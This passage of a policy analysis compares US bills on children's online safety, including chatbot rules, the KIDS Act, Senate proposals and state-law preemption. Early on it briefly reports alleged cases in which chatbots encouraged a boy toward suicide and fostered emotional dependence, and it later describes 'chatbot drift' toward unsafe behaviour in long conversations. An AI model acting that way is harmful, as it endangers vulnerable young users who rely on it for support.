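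Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, spoke of Adam Raine, who ended his life after seeking emotional support from ChatGPT. Kelly asked how Congress could stop chatbots from trying to diagnose, manage or treat children.

These are members' brief accounts of disputed cases, and neither Soto nor Kelly said what the provider knew about the boy's age. If the provider did not know his age and had not wilfully ignored the signs, the bill would have required nothing of it. The comparison below assumes the provider knew.

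| What members described | What the SAFE BOTs Act would have required |
|---|---|
| A chatbot prompting a boy towards suicide | Hotline details if he raised suicide, but no ban on encouraging it |
| Manipulation | An AI notice at the first conversation and when he asked, but no rule against manipulation or emotional dependence |
| Sexually explicit material | A policy covering images, but not text |
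| Reliance on a chatbot for emotional support | Advice to take a break after three continuous hours |
| Attempts to diagnose or treat a child | No false claim to hold a licence, but no limit on the treatment itself |

The hotline rule is the closest match and might save lives, since it shows a child where to get help at the right moment. The bill requires the referral that Torous had recommended at the November hearing, but the chatbot could display the number and then continue the same conversation, and no one would be required to alert a parent.

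Soto was therefore right that the bill bears on the Setzer case, but it would mostly have addressed secondary parts of the alleged harm. Most of its specific duties concern notices shown at particular moments, while the allegations concern what the chatbot said over the course of a relationship.

### What changed in the KIDS Act

Guthrie put the chatbot provisions into the KIDS Act in March 2026. He offered the full committee the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which kept the ban on false professional claims, both disclosures and the three-hour break. It moved the mental health study and the AWARE Act into a separate title on research and education.

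The March text narrowed the policies on gambling and drugs, requiring providers to address only the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco or alcohol that the law restricts for minors. Both versions would cover a chatbot that urged a 15-year-old to place a bet, but the later one might not cover a chatbot that only explained how to open a betting account. The March text also replaced "illegal drugs" with "narcotic drugs", a narrower term in federal law. The chatbot provisions did not mention cannabis, which the KOSA provisions in the same package listed separately.

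A new clause made clear that providers would not have to block information about preventing or reducing these harms, so a teenager could still ask, for example, how to help a friend who had taken too many pills.

Pallone opposed the package at that stage, saying "These bills would leave our kids less safe online than they are today," according to Axios's *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. By the floor debate on 29 June, he was urging members to vote for a revised text and named "dangerous AI chatbots" among the harms it would address.

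One of the revision's two important changes to the chatbot rules replaced wilful disregard with a "should have known" test. This helps the 15-year-old with the algebra homework, because an enforcer could now argue that a reasonably diligent provider would have recognised a ninth grader. The House kept a clause saying that providers need not collect new age data, so the provider would have to draw that conclusion from information it already had. As with KOSA, a cautious provider might still check ages to make sure it complied.

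The other change would require providers to have policies on "sexual exploitation and abuse" instead of sexual material harmful to minors. The new term covers child sexual abuse images, sex trafficking, and crimes such as enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity. Enticement can happen in text, so the definition no longer depends entirely on pictures. But ordinary sexual role-play with a chatbot would not clearly amount to any of these crimes, and the new wording no longer covers legal adult pornography that a chatbot shows to a child. The SCREEN Act provisions would rarely close this gap, because they apply only to services where more than a third of the material is sexual.

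The House also limited state attorneys general to bringing these cases in federal court, removing the option of state court. The chatbot rules still did not cover 17-year-olds. Under another part of the package, a new Commerce Department partnership would publish voluntary best practices on limiting or opting out of chatbots.

### Stricter proposals in the Senate

When Soto asked what rules chatbots needed, Thayer praised the House proposals and also pointed to a bill by Senators Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal. Their GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot providers verify users' ages. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide. The House bill would instead let teenagers keep using companions, with rules meant to make that use safer.

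Two other Senate bills would let minors keep using chatbots under much tighter conditions. Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and John Curtis of Utah and Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California introduced one that gives parents most of the control. According to *CHATBOT Act*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. Teenagers could have their own accounts, but only after a parent was notified and consented. If a teenager's account was not linked to a family account, its safeguards would stay at the most protective settings.

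The CHATBOT Act would also limit how long a minor can talk to a chatbot and how much the chatbot can remember. Its sponsors say long conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift", in which a chatbot's behaviour becomes less safe as the exchange goes on. These limits address long conversations better than the House's advice to take a break, because they do not rely on the child to stop. But the consent rule might prevent a teenager with a neglectful or abusive parent, the kind of child Pallone worried about at the hearing, from opening an account.

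The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which Curtis and Schiff introduced in June 2026. It would instead require a provider to treat every user as a child unless it has verified that the user is at least 18. The provider must use age-estimation technology or, if it has no conflicting information, rely on an age signal from an operating system or app store.

| User | SAFE BOTs Act, December 2025 | House-passed KIDS Act, June 2026 | SAFE KIDS Act, June 2026 |
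|---|---|---|---|
| 15, gives true age | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| 15, age unknown | Protected only if the provider wilfully disregarded the signs | Protected if the provider should have known | Protected by default |
| 17, gives true age | Not protected | Not protected by the chatbot rules | Protected |

The SAFE KIDS Act also addresses most of what members described in the Setzer and Raine cases. A provider could not knowingly or recklessly offer children a chatbot that encourages suicide or emotional dependence on it, or that produces sexually explicit content. The chatbot could not urge a child to keep secrets from a parent, or try to diagnose or treat a child unless it was a regulated medical device. The AI notice would reappear at least every 30 minutes. If a child was at imminent risk of suicide, the provider would normally have to alert a parent whose account was linked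 to the child's.

Independent auditors would test the chatbot every year through controlled accounts, so a good written policy would not be enough to satisfy the law. A provider that failed to maintain a safeguard would face a penalty of $1,000 per violation for each user, rising to $10,000 for wilful breaches of the rules on sexual exploitation. Only the FTC could enforce the bill, with no role for state attorneys general, which is a weakness for anyone who shares the Democrats' doubts about the agency.

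As Mullin feared, the stronger protection would require adults who want an unrestricted chatbot to go through an age check, and a provider that guessed wrong would treat an adult as a child. The bill would also be easier to challenge in court, because its bans on what a chatbot may say to a child depend on content, which can lead judges to apply strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges may apply a lenient test to rules that make a company disclose plain facts about its own product, and the House's AI notice fits that description well.

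None of the three Senate bills is part of the House-passed KIDS Act. The Senate could consider them separately or add some of their provisions to the KIDS Act.

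## Whether federal rules would override state laws, and what became of the package

By the time of the hearing, several states had passed chatbot laws that were stricter in some ways than the SAFE BOTs Act. A short clause near the end of the bill would determine whether it overrode those laws. Many of the other bills had similar clauses.

### Three ways to treat state law

If a federal law required chatbots to suggest a break after three hours and a state law required one after one hour, "relates to" preemption would void the state law because both laws deal with breaks. It would not matter that the state law was stricter or that a company could easily follow both.

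Conflict preemption would probably leave the state rule in force, because a chatbot can follow both rules by suggesting a break after one hour and again after three. The company could still argue that Congress chose three hours as a deliberate compromise and that the state rule obstructs that compromise.

A federal minimum, or "floor", rules out that argument because it expressly allows states to go further. Members at the hearing contrasted it with a "ceiling", which stops states from adding protections of their own.

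The exact reach of a "relates to" clause is uncertain. The same phrase appears in the federal law on employee benefit plans, and in 1995 the Supreme Court declined to read it literally in that law because almost everything relates to everything else. Courts might therefore leave in force some of the state laws that critics feared losing. But a company facing a state lawsuit would have good reason to argue for the broadest reading, and the state would have to spend time and money answering that argument.

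### The clauses in three of the bills

House KOSA used the broad wording. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, describes the clause as barring states from making or enforcing laws that "relate to this Act". The clause could clearly be used against a state law requiring platforms to protect teenagers from eating disorder content, even though House KOSA imposes no duty concerning eating disorders.

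The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3149* (2026), the March version of the App Store Accountability Act, also has a section on preemption, next to one that lets states enforce the federal rules. Thayer had said that three states already had similar laws. A "relates to" clause would override all three, while a conflict clause would leave them in force wherever a store could obey both sets of rules. Families might lose little at first because the federal and state duties are so similar. They would lose more later if a state wanted to fix a weakness in the federal system, such as inaccurate age ratings, and no longer had the power to.

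The SAFE BOTs Act is worded differently. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safeguarding Adolescents From Exploitative BOTs Act* (2025), no state could keep or enforce a law that "covers a matter described in" the bill's duties. In a 1993 railway safety case, the Supreme Court treated "covering" as more restrictive than "relating to". The comparison is imperfect because the test in the railway law was whether a federal rule covered the subject of a state law, while the test here is whether a state law covers a matter in the federal bill. Still, the case suggests that the bill would override a state law only if that law dealt with one of the listed matters, such as disclosure or breaks, and not merely because it concerned children and chatbots.

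The criticism of "relates to" therefore applies only partly to this bill. Its clause covers fewer state laws, but it still overrides the stricter rules among them along with the weaker ones.

It also has no exceptions, even for lawsuits over injuries. The SAFE BOTs Act uses the phrase "other provision having the force and effect of law," which the Supreme Court held in a 2014 airline case to include rules that judges develop in deciding lawsuits. A provider sued over a teenager's death could therefore argue that a court may not require more warnings than the bill requires. That argument might fail, since ordinary negligence law is not about hotline notices, but the family would still have to contest it.

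Another problem is that the duties on providers would begin a year after enactment, but the bill does not delay the clause on state laws. Read literally, the bill would end the state protections immediately and leave children with neither set of rules for a year.

### What would happen to three states' chatbot laws

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up something like a relationship with the user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that restricts the use of AI in therapy. The table shows how the SAFE BOTs clause would probably affect the main provisions of these laws.

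| State | Provision | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Tell known minors that the chatbot is AI | Falls | The bill requires the same disclosure |
| California | Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break | Falls | The bill covers breaks |
| California | Take measures against sexually explicit images for known minors | Falls | The bill covers sexual images |
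| California | Take measures to stop the chatbot telling known minors to engage in sexual conduct | Uncertain | The bill's definition covers images, not text |
| California | Maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm | Uncertain | The bill requires hotline details but does not limit what a chatbot says about suicide |
| California | Report each year to a state office on crisis referrals | Survives | The bill has no reporting duty |
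| New York | Tell users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | Falls for minors, uncertain for adults | The bill covers this disclosure, but only for minors |
| New York | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Referral falls for minors, detection uncertain | The bill covers hotline details but not detection |
| Illinois | Bar AI from providing therapy | Survives | The bill covers only false claims to hold a licence |
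| Illinois | Limit how licensed therapists use AI | Survives | The bill regulates chatbot providers, not therapists |

The state provisions most likely to be overridden are those closest to the federal duties, including some that are stricter. New York, for example, requires chatbots to repeat the notice that they are AI during a long conversation, which the SAFE BOTs Act does not.

New York's rule could also protect adults better than children. If a court decided that the federal bill covered only disclosures to minors, a 40-year-old in New York would still get a reminder every three hours, but a 15-year-old whose age the provider knew would not. A court could avoid that result by deciding that the bill overrides New York's rule for everyone, but then adults would get no notice.

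The Illinois ban on AI therapy is safer than its supporters feared, at least under this clause. The federal bill does not restrict treatment itself, though a provider might argue that both laws are about chatbots acting as professionals. That argument would be much stronger under a "relates to" clause.

California also lets people sue when a violation injures them, but that right would be of little use for any duty the federal law overrode.

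### The argument at the hearing

Schakowsky asked Ruane to name the biggest gap in the 19 bills, and Ruane chose preemption. Ruane warned that the "relates to" standard could displace general state laws that also protect children, including consumer protection, injury and privacy laws (Hendrix, 2025, *House Hearing on Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online*). Texas, for example, treats all children's data as sensitive and protects it more strictly than the 1998 federal law does. Ruane thought the bills would probably override that protection, leaving children worse off than before Congress acted.

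Ruane also worried that a broad preemption clause would prevent states from responding quickly to new products while leaving the gaps in federal law unfilled. States were "light years ahead" on chatbots, and the federal bills mostly dealt with older services.

Obernolte made the best case for a single standard. He asked why Congress, once it had found a balance between protection and freedom, should let each state choose a different one. He added that large companies could follow 50 sets of rules, but "two people in a garage" might not be able to. Lekas similarly said that differing state laws confused companies and consumers, and that children everywhere should have the same high level of protection.

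The argument for a single standard is more persuasive for some rules than for others. Different technical formats for an age signal would burden small developers without making any child safer. A single standard is harder to defend where the federal rule is weak, as it is for chatbots, because every child would have the same low level of protection.

Republicans were divided on preemption. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said that legislators in his state had contacted him and that preemption was their main concern. He asked how Congress could justify setting a ceiling and telling states "you guys can just watch". He also suggested to Thayer that overriding state rules on parental consent or curfews, without adopting comparable ones, would protect companies' business models from the states.

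Thayer largely agreed with Ruane about the clauses and told Bentz that he liked "a more conflict type of preemption", even though he had told Guthrie that a child in Texas should be as well protected as one in California. When Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, asked the witnesses to choose, Thayer and Ruane both preferred conflict preemption. Lekas said his association's members were still reviewing the wording. Berkman had told Bentz that his group judged preemption bill by bill and considered it uncontroversial in Sammy's Law.

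Houchin defended federal standards by arguing that states should not be able to "go below" them, and cited California's age standard of 13 as an example of what she wanted to prevent. That is a good argument for a federal minimum, but the preemption clause in her SAFE BOTs Act would also stop states from going above the federal standard.

### The moratorium and the executive order

Democrats suspected that the children's bills were part of an effort to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House had included in a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Clarke accused Republicans of continuing to "entertain the idea" after that defeat. She said that all 50 states had introduced AI legislation that year, and that a broad federal override would undo work such as New York's law on AI companions.

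Ruane pointed to reports that Congress might attach a ban on state AI laws to a children's safety package. That would have been far more damaging than the SAFE BOTs clause alone, because the ban could have overridden state provisions that the clause would leave in force, such as Illinois's limits on AI in therapy.

On 11 December, the same day as the subcommittee markup, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He also called for a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI rules.

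The order said that this proposal should not override otherwise lawful state child safety laws, which partly answered Clarke's concern. But the exception applied only to the proposed legislation and did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The order also could not cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress or the courts could do that, so the wording of the children's bills still mattered.

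### From the March text to the June compromise

When the full committee approved the KIDS Act on a party-line vote in March 2026, the package still had preemption sections in six places. Guthrie's text, which the House published, had softened at least one of them. The section on pornography sites overrode state laws only to the extent that they required those sites to use technical age checks. It did not override laws on contracts, injuries or defective products, criminal laws, or general consumer protection laws.

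The section would still have displaced many state laws. Mary Miller of Illinois, who sponsored the SCREEN Act, later told the House that more than two dozen states required age checks on adult websites. The March text would have overridden those requirements, including the Texas requirement the Supreme Court had upheld in *Paxton*, and replaced them with a federal rule that no court had yet tested.

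The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the exceptions were too weak (AAJ, 2026). It called the exception for general consumer protection law "meaningless" because companies could claim that a law was no longer general once a state applied it to technology. That overstates the problem, since a ban on deceptive advertising is still a general law when a state enforces it against one company. But companies would probably have tried the argument, and AAJ's members, who bring such cases, would have had to answer it.

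The committee put off COPPA 2.0 in March because the Senate had just passed its own version and Guthrie said talks between the parties were making progress. On 22 June, Guthrie and Pallone announced a deal on the whole package. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported that Democrats had earlier objected to preemption because they thought the bill would remove too many state laws without an adequate federal standard to replace them. The deal gave Democrats a federal floor, privacy protections for children and teenagers, and a registry of data brokers.

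The negotiators made further changes four days later, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). They dropped the requirement that platforms' policies on harm take technical feasibility into account. They also extended the controls on design features to those that "encourage" compulsive use, so that families would not have to wait for a feature to cause compulsive use.

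### The House vote

The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used suspension of the rules, a fast-track procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority, which was 256 of the 384 votes cast. Because amendments were barred, no member could force a vote on adding the Senate's duty of care.

Several of the sharpest critics from December now supported the bill. Castor urged a "strong 'yes' vote". Schrier said that she still wanted a duty of care and hoped to get more from negotiations with the Senate. This position was easier to defend because the bill allowed stricter state laws, so voting for a modest federal bill no longer meant giving up stronger protections in their own states.

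### Whether the bill sets a floor

Pallone told the House, "The KIDS Act is a floor, not a ceiling." He said that states could pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care, and that existing lawsuits by families and state attorneys general could continue.

The text in the Congressional Record largely supports him. A single section replaces the separate clauses and overrides a state law only where it conflicts with the act. It leaves in place state law on contracts, injuries and product liability, and lets states give minors "greater protection". The House put the same wording into the 1998 children's privacy law. The Center for Democracy & Technology, Ruane's organisation, called the new provision "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*.

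Every state provision in the table above would probably remain in force under this text. California and New York could keep their three-hour reminders, and Illinois could keep its limits on AI therapy, because a provider can comply with both these and the federal rules. The general effective date also removes the year-long gap in the SAFE BOTs Act, since the chatbot duties and the section on state laws would take effect at the same time. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of a law the act would probably override, one that prohibited gaming platforms from limiting users' financial transactions. The act requires those platforms to let families set such limits.

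Pallone's promise is less certain to hold for consumer protection lawsuits. The March section on pornography sites explicitly preserved general consumer protection laws, but the June text lists only contract, tort (the law of civil injuries) and product liability. An attorney general suing under a state consumer law would have to show that the law did not conflict with the act or gave minors greater protection. Most such cases could probably meet that test, and Pallone's statement of Congress's intent might help, but judges give more weight to the text.

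The act also does not define "greater protection". A state might require chatbot providers to let parents read a teenager's conversations. Supporters would say this protects the child, but Pallone's concern about abusive parents implies that it could endanger some teenagers. If such a law conflicted with a federal rule, a court would have to decide whether the law provided greater protection.

Companies would not get the single standard that Obernolte and Lekas wanted, and Pillsbury warned them not to assume that the bill would create one. The two people in a garage would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state rules. The bill is more uniform on challenges to its constitutionality, which only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear.

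### The Senate's response

The compromise did not satisfy the main senators working on the issue. Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, all opposed the House bill, chiefly because it lacked the duty of care. Cantwell and Blumenthal also said the bill could affect state privacy laws and lawsuits against technology companies, according to IAPP's *US House passes the KIDS Act*.

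The passed text addresses much of the second objection by preserving injury claims and stricter state privacy laws, but an indirect risk remains. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, told a briefing that the bill would serve as a shield for companies in court. A company that had followed the federal rules could argue to a jury that Congress considered those precautions reasonable, though the jury would not have to agree.

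Free-speech groups objected for the opposite reason. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the bill would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet". A Senate compromise that added a duty of care might therefore win over Blackburn and Blumenthal but strengthen this opposition.

The old dispute over AI laws also continued. *Kids safety package wins House approval* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described the House and Senate as deadlocked over which children's bills to pass and whether to block some state AI laws at the same time. The floor in the KIDS Act would not prevent Congress from blocking state laws, because Congress could preserve state chatbot laws in one bill and override them in another.

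Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had planned a markup of KOSA and other children's bills, and Cantwell feared that the House package might be included. On 5 August the committee approved its own bills, so the two chambers were working from different texts. The KIDS Act would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, according to EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*. COPPA 2.0 had come closest to agreement because both chambers had passed a version, but the House had passed its version only as part of the larger package.

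By November, some senators had turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Congress passes one almost every year, so members often try to attach unrelated measures to it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that a package of amendments to the Senate's version included a bill by Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The bill would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse.

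The Hawley–Durbin bill would give victims a stronger federal right to sue, which the KIDS Act would not. But it deals with one severe kind of harm and would not create the KIDS Act's parental tools, privacy rules or chatbot duties. Mollenkamp's article mentions neither the KIDS Act nor KOSA as part of the defence bill effort. If the Senate does not act on the KIDS Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
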